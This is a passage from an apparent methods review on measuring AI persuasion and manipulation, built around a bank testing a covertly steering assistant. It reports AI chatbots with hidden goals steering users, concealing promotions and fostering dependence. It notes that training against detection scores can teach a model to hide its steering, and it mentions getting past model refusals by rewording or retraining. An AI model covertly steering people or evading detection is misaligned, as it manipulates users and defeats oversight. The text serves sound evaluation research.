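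In the full comparison, leaving out open refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Nearly all of the increase came from MakeMeSay and MakeMePay, the two tests that involve tricking someone in conversation. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay, and both it and the open model GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every round of MakeMePay.

Willingness matters for the product customers use, but ability also matters if someone gets around the refusals, for example by rewording the request or retraining an open model. Developers can measure ability more directly by testing a version from before the final safety training. The bank should count the conversations in which its steering assistant promoted the fund, because a small effect could mean that the assistant mostly didn't follow its instructions.

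### Persuasiveness and general capability

Dementaviciute and colleagues measured each model's capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. The models' ranking on Subjective Opinion was closer to their capability ranking than to their ranking on any other persuasion test. Their ranking on False Claim was closer to the reverse of the capability ranking, because the more capable models declined more often.

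Removing the part of each ranking that capability predicts lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so capability accounted for nearly all of the similarity between those two rankings. Some correlation with capability is reasonable, since better reasoning may be part of what makes a model persuasive. But a report that a new model is more persuasive should also state how much more capable it is, or readers may mistake general progress for a specific gain in persuasiveness.

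The five tests that the researchers class as rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three reliable tests of manipulation averaged 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other tests. This pattern could be due to chance, because there were so few tests and the researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping them.

### Whether simulated users change their minds as people do

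Agreement between automated tests would not show that people react the same way. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared 391 people in the UK with simulations of them. The people rated their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, read three Reddit comments on each subject, and rated their stance again. Six models then received each person's demographic details, personality scores and starting stance, read the same comments, and predicted the new stance.

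Five of the six models had no detectable bias in either direction. The average error for an individual ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Much of this accuracy probably came from including the starting stance in the input, since many people didn't change their minds. When the models had to predict the starting stance from the other details, all six got both the starting and the final stances wrong. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference to accuracy.

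Even when they started with the right stance, simulated users changed their minds more often than people but in smaller steps, and most of the models put too many users in the middle of the scale. A simulator like this could give the bank the right average change but the wrong number of customers who crossed the midpoint. Simulated users' rankings of which comments were convincing also had almost no correlation with people's (−0.04 to 0.02). People disagreed with one another too, which limits how well any simulator could predict an individual's ranking.

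*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) supports the same conclusion with real arguments. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta, which the original poster awards to a reply that changed their view, and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged whether each reply would change their view. They were wrong 41–46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these errors may not be misjudgments, because a reply may have earned no delta only because the poster never read it.

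The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, which suggests they judge arguments in similar ways. Replies that brought in new material convinced people more often, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

### Customers who lose interest

Real customers wander off, but paid participants playing customers rarely do, because researchers give them a goal. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each and had a model write the customer's next message. An LLM judge then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

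Customers who never paid resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but in 13.5% of the simulated ones. They were considering the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones. When one real customer said he was busy, the simulated one asked the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones, so a developer who relied on the simulation would overestimate how well pitching works.

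Instructions that allowed the simulated customers to be bored or impatient removed most of the overall bias. But the simulator still overrated non-buyers relative to buyers by 0.29 of a stage on a five-stage scale, compared with 0.30 before. Chen concludes that better instructions cannot solve the problem.

That conclusion is too strong, because the simulator was not told who would later pay. A customer who has lost his job but hasn't mentioned it is more likely to write "busy" and also less likely to pay. Even a perfect simulator, working only from the conversation so far, would therefore make eventual non-buyers somewhat too keen and eventual buyers somewhat too reluctant. The new instructions produced this pattern. Without them, however, the simulated customers were too keen overall, which was a failure of the simulator.

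Simulated users can sound human without making decisions as people do. In *SWE-Together* (2026), annotators compared coding sessions with real and simulated users and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of judgments, close to chance. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five experts chose among six candidate simulators by rating how realistic their behaviour seemed. A simulated customer who politely asks the price could do well on both checks even if it doesn't decide whether to buy as a real customer would.

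### How simulated users react to disagreement

A persuasive assistant often contradicts the user, so a simulated user has to respond to contradiction as a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which an assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with messages that simulators wrote from the same point. A message counted as pushback if the user doubted or rejected the assistant's position, or insisted on their own.

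| Who replied | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 6.4 points |

The level of pushback and its sensitivity to the assistant's behaviour are separate. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back far too often but clearly did so more after a challenge. GPT-6 Luna was closer to the right level and did not respond to the difference at all. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a confrontational assistant annoys people would learn more from Opus. (The two Claude models replied in only about 200 of the conversations, so their figures are less precise.)

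As a simulated user, GPT-6 Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It pushed back 21% of the time when an LLM judge considered the assistant's challenge correct, and 49% of the time when the judge considered it incorrect. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time, respectively. A simulated bank customer might therefore dispute a false claim about fees that many real customers would accept, which would make a dishonest assistant look less persuasive than it is.

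The size of Luna's failure is uncertain because an LLM judge classified the messages and may have missed some pushback. Luna often answered a challenge by claiming that the assistant had misunderstood, and about half of those replies may have been disguised insistence. Counting them as pushback would narrow the gap between Luna and real users from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

### When the choice of simulated user changes the ranking

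Errors like these matter more if they affect some persuaders more than others, and PersuasionTrace, a system for tracking beliefs during a conversation, provides evidence that they do. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare five recent models with a deliberately useless persuader, a program that only repeated that the proposition under discussion was true (or false).

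Each persuader faced three kinds of simulated user. The first was an ordinary language model, and the second was a language model given a description of how the user's beliefs were connected. The third used a *Bayesian network*, which stores a probability for each of several linked beliefs. For this third kind, a language model split the persuader's message into claims, a formula raised or lowered the probabilities, and the language model then wrote a reply that matched the new probabilities.

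The useless persuader came second out of six against the ordinary language model, first against the one with the description, and last against the Bayesian network. The people in the study faced only GPT-5, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to the repeated sentence, but they are unlikely to have found it more convincing than the best models' arguments.

The Bayesian network can pass this check without being an accurate copy of people. An LLM judge rated how human the conversations seemed, giving the Bayesian network 81 out of 100, real conversations 80, and the other two simulators about 64. But when Moore and colleagues compared the simulators' predicted beliefs with those of people who had started from similar positions, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.143 for the Bayesian network and 0.145 for each of the others. That comparison covered 76 people and one proposition,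 and the researchers treat it as a pilot.

### When a different assistant creates a different customer

A simulated user's age and past can depend on what the assistant writes, unlike a real person's, because the language model uses the conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave out. If the version of the bank's assistant that steers customers talks about growth and risk, the model may play an experienced investor, while the same instructions may produce a cautious saver after a neutral conversation. The difference between the two customers' final ratings then combines the effect of steering with the difference in who they are.

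Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They gave simulated users an age and a sex and had them discuss a book or film with an assistant that either praised or criticized it. They then asked the simulated users *negative control* questions, which cover characteristics the conversation could not have changed, such as race and political party. For many models, the answers differed depending on whether the assistant had praised or criticized the work.

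The researchers measured the difference by comparing the shares of users who gave each answer:

distance = ½ × sum of the absolute differences between the shares

Suppose 50% of the bank's simulated customers describe themselves as experienced investors after the steered conversation and 30% after the neutral one. The rest describe themselves as inexperienced, so the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. Chance alone produces a distance above zero, so the bank should also calculate the distance between two random halves of the customers who used one version.

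The remedy is to give more details about the customer and keep them the same for both versions. In an experiment with survey questions, adding general facts such as income and education at first increased the distance for several models. Details closely related to the topic usually reduced it, although some models hardly improved. For the bank, these details would include the customer's investing experience, savings and attitude to losses.

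### Judging the text and predicting its effect

LLM judges are better at judging a text than at predicting its effect on people. On the Rationale test, Dementaviciute and colleagues compared their judge with 211 human verdicts about which of two texts was more persuasive. The judge agreed with 77% of them, about as often as two LLM judges agreed with each other. This agreement doesn't show that the judge can predict whether a text will persuade anyone.

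*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this with PUPPET, a set of conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and the UK. Participants asked for advice on everyday matters such as money, health or loneliness. In some conversations the model had a hidden goal, such as making the person more dependent on it, and in others it had none. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

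The researchers then had GPT-4o apply nine scores from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. Eight had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, none distinguishable from zero. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The detectors may still find manipulative language, as intended. But as in the Google DeepMind study of manipulative tactics, finding the language did not show how much people's beliefs had changed.

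Four models then predicted each person's second rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding information about the person's background and personality did not consistently improve the predictions. GPT-4o did best without it, but its typical error was still 20 points, only slightly better than the error of about 22 points from predicting the average change for everyone.

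Errors in predictions for individuals can cancel out in an average. On average, GPT-4o's predictions were 1.3 points too low and Llama 3.1's were 2.8 points too high. A constant error would disappear when the bank subtracts the neutral group from the steered one. But Llama's errors were larger when the assistant had a harmful goal, so subtraction would not fully remove them. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

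### Why agreement between simulators is not enough

Agreement among several simulators is not enough reason to trust their result. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested this with 60 survey questions in 12 countries, for which the real answers were known. Six simulators predicted what share of people in each country would choose each answer. About 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six, so they often agreed on a wrong figure.

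Comparisons between two countries were somewhat more accurate than estimates for a single country, with an average error of 17 percentage points instead of about 20, because 65% of the shared error was the same everywhere and cancelled out. The bank cannot count on even this small improvement, since Huang and Lin and colleagues found errors that change with the assistant's behaviour.

### Checking simulated users against people

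The bank can find out whether a particular simulator works for its own assistant. The procedure resembles any other held-out test:

1. *Fix the simulator and the judge.* The evaluators freeze dated versions of both models, along with their instructions. Any correction for the simulator's errors also needs testing on new people. When Zerhoudi estimated a correction from seven countries and applied it to the other five, the average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.
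2. *Run the cheap checks.* Simulated customers should not change their ratings much when an assistant only repeats that the fund is good, and their investing experience should not depend on which version they used.
3. *Put people and simulated users through the same test.* Both need the same two versions of the assistant, the same topics and the same questions. The simulated users should start with the baseline ratings of real customers.
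4. *Compare the direction, size and ranking of the effects separately.* A simulator can be right about one and wrong about another.
5. *Repeat the comparison for each new model.* A new assistant may use arguments to which the simulator reacts unrealistically. A newer simulator is not necessarily better either. In the study by Pohl and colleagues, the large GPT-5.2 made bigger errors than the lighter Gemini 3 Flash.

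The direction of an effect is the easiest thing to check. If steering raises people's ratings, it should also raise simulated users' ratings, both overall and in important subgroups, such as customers who start out opposed to the fund.

To compare sizes, the evaluators decide in advance how large an error they can accept. Suppose this margin is 3 points. On the 12 questions tested, steering moved people by 6 points with a standard error of 0.92, and suppose the simulated effect has a standard error of 0.5. The difference between the two effects has a standard error of √(0.92² + 0.5²) = 1.05, so its interval extends about 2.1 points each way. Zerhoudi's rule gives one of three verdicts:

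| Simulated effect | Difference from people | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 points | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 | Supported, because the whole interval is within the margin |
| 9 points | 3 | 0.9 to 5.1 | Unresolved |
| 12 points | 6 | 3.9 to 8.1 | Contradicted, because the whole interval is outside it |

The third verdict, "unresolved", prevents an inconclusive result from a small study being counted as a success. With 600 people per group, the interval is too wide for the bank to ever confirm that the simulator is accurate to within 2 points. In Zerhoudi's comparisons between countries, with a margin of ten percentage points, 20% of the simulated differences were supported, 32% were contradicted and 48% were unresolved.

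Checking whether a simulated user ranks assistants correctly requires many assistants. *AutoSim* (2026) describes a simulated user that ranked twelve search systems much as official assessments did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.66. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the simulator agreed with the official assessments on about 83% of pairs. The interval for tau ran from 0.30 to 0.90, or from 65% to 95% of pairs. A bank with two versions of one assistant has only one pair to compare, so it cannot check a ranking.

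None of these studies compares how well simulated users and people notice steering. A simulated customer may know more about sales tactics than most real customers, so the bank needs people to estimate *d*′, even if simulated customers predict ratings well.

Simulation is hardest to validate in the scenarios that most need it, because evaluators cannot, for example, expose real people in debt to an assistant that urges them to borrow. They can validate the simulator on a milder case, such as an imaginary loan, but it may be less accurate in the harmful one. In the harmful case, they can report with some confidence how often the assistant tried to push the loan and which false claims it made. The share of simulated customers who agreed to borrow is much weaker evidence of what real customers would do.

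## How persuasion, detection and register affect one another

The bank's steering version moved ratings by 6 points, and users could barely tell it from the neutral one. Experiments only partly support the idea that helping users notice such a push would let them resist it. Some warnings roughly halve a chatbot's influence, while others have a clearer effect on people's opinion of the chatbot than on their decisions. The assistant's register may also affect both how much it influences people and how easily they notice that influence, so evaluators have to interpret the three measurements together.

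### Whether warnings protect people

The disclosure experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured how far opinions moved. Before talking to the same policy chatbot, participants saw either no notice, an AI label, or the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of the 3,208 Americans in their two experiments a more general warning that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue.

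Flattery may be harder to resist than argument. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no banner above the chat, some saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, and the rest saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version of the warning also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

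*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether people recognise manipulation and whether they resist it. The 150 participants planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring a brand, at ten set points. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, and the researchers recorded how often they followed the suggestions that came with a tactic. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked whenever monitoring software suspected a tactic.

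| What people saw | Effect on influence | Effect on recognition or opinion of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI label on a policy chatbot | Opinions moved 13.1 points, compared with 12.6 without a label | No significant change in awareness of persuasion |
| The same label and the chatbot's instructions | Opinions moved 6.3 points | Awareness of persuasion rose by 0.7 on a seven-point scale |
| Warning that an AI may be trying to persuade | Opinion change fell by 48% | No significant change in trust in AI |
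| Warning about flattery | No significant change in how right people felt or in their willingness to repair the conflict | Trust fell by 0.11–0.18 standard deviations |
| Alert during the chat that people could dismiss | People followed 53.7% of steered suggestions, compared with 71.7% without an alert | No significant change in flagging or reported awareness |

Nearly everyone already knew the policy chatbot was an AI, so labeling it as one gave them no new information. People who saw the instructions learned that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Seeing the instructions reduced the change in opinion by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.3), but these people's opinions still moved by 6.3 points. They also argued back more in their heads, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked about this only after the final opinion rating, so they don't claim that arguing back caused the smaller change.

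Telling people which side the AI will take apparently adds little to a warning's effect. In the second experiment by Orchinik and Rand, the general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.2 points, and a version that also revealed the AI's side reduced it by 3.5. Both figures are uncertain by more than 3 points, so the two warnings could still differ in effect.

The 48% figure may understate how much the warning protects people. It is a share of the total before-and-after change in opinion, and some of that change was probably regression to the mean, because the AI mostly argued against people's existing views. Suppose opinions move 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, and regression accounts for 2 points in each group. The warning then halves the total change but cuts persuasion by two-thirds, from 6 points to 2.

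The flattery study provides weaker evidence against these results than its title suggests. The two flattery warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with intervals for the change from about −0.20 to 0.03. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and these intervals include a reduction of that size. Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the study doesn't show how much the flattery influenced them. If it had raised their belief by 0.2 standard deviations, a warning that halved its influence would have lowered that belief by 0.1, which is close to the measured effects.

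There are two plausible reasons why flattery might still work after a warning. A reader can discount an argument by doubting its evidence, but flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the labels did not change that feeling. People may also believe that flattery works only on others.

In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, the alert changed people's behaviour but did not detectably increase their recognition of steering. One reason may be that the alert had already pointed out the suspicious message, so people had little reason to flag it themselves. The study also had only 30 people per group, so it could detect only large differences. Alerts that required a written reply worked no better than alerts people could dismiss, and may have worked worse (people who had to reply followed 63.0% of the steered suggestions).

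The alerts may have made people warier of all advice, and a customer who rejects good and bad advice equally is not usefully protected. The software also raised alerts on about four messages per person that the researchers had scripted as neutral. The compliance rate covers only steered suggestions, so it does not show whether people became less willing to follow other advice too.

A warning can also fail because people don't mind being influenced. In the shopping experiment, most people chose a sponsored book despite a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The book was free, so someone who liked the look of it had little reason to refuse it just because it was sponsored.

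### Why users who noticed are not a fair comparison

The bank already knows which of its 600 steered users reported being guided, so it could compare their ratings with those of the other steered users. The comparison would not show whether noticing protects people, because noticing happens after the conversation has begun and depends on the person and on how the conversation went.

In the following invented example, a third of the steered users are wary of banks and the rest trust them. Wary users more often report being guided and are harder to persuade, but noticing the guidance does not itself affect whether anyone is persuaded.

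| Users | Number | Reported guidance | Effect on those who reported it | Effect on those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | 200 | 100 | 2 points | 2 points |
| Trusting | 400 | 32 | 8 points | 8 points |
| All | 600 | 132 | 3.5 points | 6.7 points |

The users who noticed the steering are mostly wary people, who would have moved by 2 points whether or not they noticed, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the last row that noticing halves the effect. The totals match the bank's actual results, a 22% hit rate and a 6-point average effect, so the mistake can't be detected from those results.

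Real data contain similar patterns. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI followed more of the steered suggestions (a correlation of 0.22) and reported less awareness of manipulation (−0.33). Adjusting for trust would not fully remove the bias, because the researchers measured trust after the tasks, when the conversation could already have changed it. The bias can also run the other way and make noticing look harmful, because customers whom the assistant pushes harder may both notice more and move further.

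Randomising something that makes noticing more likely would solve this problem. The bank could give half the users of each version a notice that the assistant may have instructions to favour a product, then compare the effect of steering with and without the notice. The analysis would include everyone assigned the notice, even those who ignored it. The test should include the neutral version because a drop in its ratings would mean that the notice also puts people off ordinary advice.

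This comparison measures the effect of displaying the notice, which is the choice the bank would be making. Measuring the effect of noticing the steering requires a further assumption, that the notice protects people only by making them notice. Suppose the notice raises the hit rate from 22% to 50% and reduces the effect of steering from 6 points to 3.2. Under that assumption, dividing the reduction by the extra share who noticed gives 2.8 ÷ 0.28 = 10 points for each additional person who noticed. But the notice could also make people more cautious in general, as the alerts in *AI Watchdog* may have done, and then 10 points would be too high.

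### What people think moved them

Asking people what influenced them is not a reliable way to measure influence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people four Amazon products. Participants rated each product after reading its description, again after seeing either customer reviews or an AI summary of reviews, and again after seeing the other source. The change in rating after each source measured its influence. Participants also ranked the sources by helpfulness.

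Participants' rankings agreed with the measured influence in about two-thirds of cases. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews above the AI summary although the summary had influenced them more, and they made the opposite mistake in only about 5%. The researchers conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries.

Part of the gap may come from the question, because a helpful source isn't always an influential one. A shopper can get a first impression from a summary and still learn more from four detailed reviews. The summaries had much more influence when people read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a good reason not to take a customer's word that the assistant made no difference to her.

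### Style as a cause of persuasion and detection

Register could affect both how convincing a model is and whether users notice being guided. A friendly reply might win a customer's trust, while one that sounds like an advert might put her on guard. The nearest published test concerns personal style. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three similar pharmaceutical shares, discussed them with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance.

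For half the participants, the AI adapted its tone, punctuation and reply length to each person's personality. For half the participants, chosen independently, it linked its arguments to facts about each person's life, such as their job, income or values. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

People found the personalised style harder to detect than personal context. When asked whether the AI's communication seemed similar to their own and tailored to them, they gave an average of 5.23 out of 7 if the style was personalised and 4.72 if it wasn't, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. For personal context, the averages were 5.57 and 3.39, a gap of 1.46 standard deviations. These gaps resemble *d*′, although people were asked about tailoring, not about whether the AI was pushing them.

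With personal context, 59.2% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without it, and people moved closer to the AI's ranking. The matched style did not move people closer, but it was a subtler treatment than the personal arguments, which mentioned a fact about the user's life in every reply. A stronger change of style might have had an effect.

People who heard the personal arguments also felt more influenced (5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46), but did not rate the AI as significantly more or less trustworthy or correct. Noticing the tailoring didn't make them immune to the arguments, but it may have given them some protection. Nobody knows how far the same arguments would have moved people who didn't notice it.

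*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides a hint that style can affect persuasion. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, 24 people each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the model secretly or openly received their heart rate and pupil size and was told to infer their state and choose a suitable tone. In those two, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% in the others, and people moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale. The more assertive style may have contributed, but the researchers did not vary style on its own.

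Wei and colleagues told all participants about the sensing halfway through, after the second conversation. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the advantage from sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Attitudes showed no comparable change, but 24 people are too few to rule out an effect. Because everyone was told at the same point, practice or tiredness could also explain the lower ratings. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend telling one randomly chosen group and not another.

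### Varying steering and register separately

The bank can test register directly by dividing its 1,200 users into four groups of 300. Two groups get the plain register and two get a chatty one, with one steering and one neutral version in each. These results are invented:

| Register | Rating, neutral version | Rating, steering version | Effect of steering | False alarms | Hits | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
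| Plain | 52 | 58 | 6 points | 12% | 22% | 0.40 |
| Chatty | 55 | 63 | 8 points | 8% | 12% | 0.23 |

The chatty register raises ratings by 3 points even without steering. It also adds 2 points to the effect of steering and makes the steering harder to notice.

If the bank had tested only two versions, and the steering one had drifted into the chatty register while the neutral one stayed plain, it would have compared 63 with 52 and found an 11-point effect. Hits and false alarms would both have been 12%, giving a *d*′ of 0. The 11-point difference would correctly describe how the two products differ, but it would overstate the effect of the sales goal when the wording stays the same.

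It is better to check the register of each version in a pilot and correct the instructions before the main test than to discard conversations in which the assistant left its register. An angry or suspicious customer can cause the assistant to drift, so discarding those conversations repeats the mistake of separating users who noticed they were being guided from users who didn't.

Adding the second register doesn't make the estimate of steering's average effect less precise, because all 1,200 users still contribute to it. As with subgroups, the difference between the 6-point and 8-point effects is much harder to detect, and would take about 2,000 users per group for 80% power.

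### Reporting three results

*Annie, Are You Okay?* recommends reporting people's perceptions of an AI alongside changes in their decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies an interface that exposes manipulation during a chat. It supports reporting both, noting that some users recognise manipulation and follow the advice anyway, while others reject the advice without identifying the manipulation. The interface reduced the change in users' beliefs, but the researchers count this as only one part of protection, along with recognising manipulation, adjusting trust and being able to leave.

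For the same reason, the bank should report a profile:

- *Persuasion:* steering raised ratings by 6 points on the questions tested, with an interval of 4.2 to 7.8.
- *Detection:* 22% of steered users and 12% of neutral users reported guidance, and *d*′ was 0.40, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.57.
- *Register:* the assistant's replies were 57% of the way from the bank's formal letters to its advisers' chats.

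The detection result means little without the persuasion result. When *d*′ is low and the persuasive effect is small, there may have been little to notice. If the effect is large, a low *d*′ is a warning sign, because most of the people the assistant persuaded had no chance to object. When both are high, users may be knowingly accepting good advice or may feel pressure they cannot resist, and the bank needs to find out which.

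There is a reasonable case for combining persuasion, detection and register into a single score. A board has to approve or reject the assistant, and developers comparing twenty versions need a ranking. If the three results are reported separately, a company can advertise the best and ignore the others. A published formula would at least make everyone use the same weights.

A board can decide without a total by setting a limit for each result in advance. It could reject any version that raises ratings by more than 3 points among customers the fund doesn't suit, however well it writes. Using an average cannot guarantee that such a version is rejected. Suppose the bank scores each result on a scale where 100 is best. One version scores 90 for limited influence, 30 for detectability and 60 for register, and another scores 30, 60 and 90. Both average 60, although the first hardly influences anyone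 and the second influences people strongly while keeping its register well.

A more careful formula might multiply the effect by the share of users who did not report guidance, here 6 × 0.78 = 4.7 points of "unnoticed influence", though this treats everyone who noticed as unaffected and ignores false alarms. The board needs a formula only if no version is best on all three results. The choice of weights then determines which version ranks highest, so the board should make that choice openly. Requiring companies to publish all three results would stop them from advertising only the best one.

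### Training against the detection score

A developer who rewards a model for a low hit rate may get a model that steers less or one that hides its steering better. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, just telling the chatbot to conceal the promotion reduced reports of bias, and the chatbot still steered many people to sponsored books. Training could hide steering better than an instruction does, because it would reward any wording that users didn't recognize as steering, including wording the developer had never thought of.

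Rewarding a high detection score could instead lead the model to make its push obvious without weakening it, and users might take the warning as a sign that someone is looking after them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a similar risk, the "protective honeypot", in which an interface alerts users to manipulation but implicitly reassures them that it is safe to continue.

Developers who want less unwanted influence should train the model to avoid pursuing the hidden goal, and save the detection questions for testing it on new users afterwards. They should then compare the change in detection with the change in influence. If retraining lowers *d*′ from 0.40 to 0.10 but the effect of steering only from 6 points to 5.5, the assistant still persuades customers almost as strongly as before, and fewer of them can tell.

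## Whether study results hold in ordinary use

The bank's 6-point effect comes from people who agreed to discuss the fund with the assistant. In ordinary use, many customers would never raise the subject, and those who did could close the chat, ask a relative or look at a rival's website. Steering might therefore change fewer decisions than the study suggests. It could also change more, if the assistant reaches many customers just as they are ready to invest.

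### Conditions that a study supplies

A person has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that most experiments measure only acceptance, because the researchers make sure that everyone receives the message. This is called *forced exposure*.

Payment keeps participants in the conversation. In the expert-persuader study, people talked for a median of 14 minutes, a length Hackenburg and colleagues consider hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that people who would never sign up for such a conversation may respond differently. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in their transcripts, where paid panel members engaged with the chatbot more readily than people who came to it through adverts on Meta's platforms.

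Researchers choose the topic in these studies, but in ordinary use it may not come up. A customer who wants to report a lost card gives the assistant no natural opening to discuss funds. Usually nobody argues the other side, and participants give their final rating within minutes, before they can talk to anyone else. Such a study can still correctly measure how the conversation affects the people who have it, but not how many customers would have it.

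### The eight-week experiment

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, let people decide what to talk about. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three arms:

- a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

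Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. With the bank's standard deviation of 20, the same effects would be about 0.7 and 7 points.

The third arm makes the small covert effect much more informative. In that arm, one open conversation changed similar people's views a lot, which counters the objection that these participants were unusually stubborn or that nobody changes their mind about the policy.

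The experiment was also large enough to rule out a big covert effect. If the arms were equal in size and nobody dropped out, a rough calculation gives an interval for that effect of about −0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. The top of that range is a third of the open conversation's effect.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Exposure could plausibly explain the gap, but the two persuasive arms also differed in other ways. The abstract doesn't report how often the policy came up or how many users noticed the covert arguments, so readers cannot tell from the overall effects which difference mattered most.

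If only one user in ten ever mentioned the policy, and covert arguments moved those users by the full 0.36, the average effect would be 0.036, almost exactly the observed figure. But several modest causes could produce the same result. Suppose that 30% of users mentioned the policy, covert arguments worked half as well as open ones, and 60% of the effect remained at the end:

0.36 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.032

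These shares are invented, but the last two are plausible. In the shopping experiment, hiding the promotion roughly halved its effect compared with the search page, and in several studies much of a conversation's effect faded within months. Competing information could reduce the effect further, since users had eight weeks to read the news and talk to friends.

An evaluator planning a field trial can add groups that separate these causes.

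| Possible cause | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Little exposure | Invite a random half of users to ask about the topic, and count the conversations in which the chatbot argued its case |
| Weaker argument when covert | Assign everyone one conversation on the topic, covert for half and open for half, and measure opinions at once |
| Fading | Randomly vary the time between the conversation and the questionnaire |
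| Competing information | Randomly give some users the opposing case as well |

Comparing users who happened to raise the topic with users who didn't would have the same flaw as comparing users who noticed steering with users who didn't.

The bank would face the same problems in a two-month trial of its assistant. At the end, it should ask users of both versions whether the assistant tried to guide them. It should also calculate *H* and *F* separately for customers who discussed investments, because a low hit rate across all customers might only mean that most of them never saw any steering.

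### Reach and effect

A simple formula combines how persuasive a message is with how many people it reaches:

total influence = people reached × share exposed × effect per exposure

Suppose the bank has a million customers and is considering two assistants. The first promotes the fund strongly to the 5% of customers who ask about investing and raises the share of them who buy it by 6 percentage points, which produces 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 3,000 extra buyers. The second adds one favourable sentence about the fund to every conversation. It reaches 60% of customers and raises the share of them who buy by 1 percentage point, which produces 1,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.01 = 6,000 extra buyers. In a test with forced exposure, the first assistant would appear six times as persuasive, although the second produces twice as many extra buyers.

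Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation for American election campaigns in 2025. They assumed that a chatbot conversation would have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, as in their survey, but used a hundredth of that figure for adverts because people pay less attention outside a study.

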